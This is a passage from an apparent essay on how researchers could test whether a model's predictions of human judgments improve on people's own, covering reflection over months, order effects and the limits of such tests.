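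Another meaning is *closer to what people would conclude after more thought*, which the regret in the present-bias case was supposed to indicate. Researchers could ask people for a judgment, give them months to read, argue and live with the consequences, and ask again. If a model predicted the later judgments better than the people themselves had, its predictions would provide useful evidence about their mistakes. To check for path dependence, researchers could give different groups the same arguments in different orders. If the groups reached very different judgments, there would be no single later judgment for the model to predict.

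Such a test would take a long time and could cover only the reflection people manage in that time. It would also count any change of mind as a correction, although people sometimes change their minds for the worse. Researchers could look separately at changes that followed new facts, more time or the company of persuasive friends, but they would need a normative assumption to decide which to trust.

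If "better" means correct by a standard that doesn't depend on what any person would ever conclude, none of these tests can detect it. A model's disagreement with everyone might then be either a moral discovery or an error, and people would have to judge the model's arguments to decide which.
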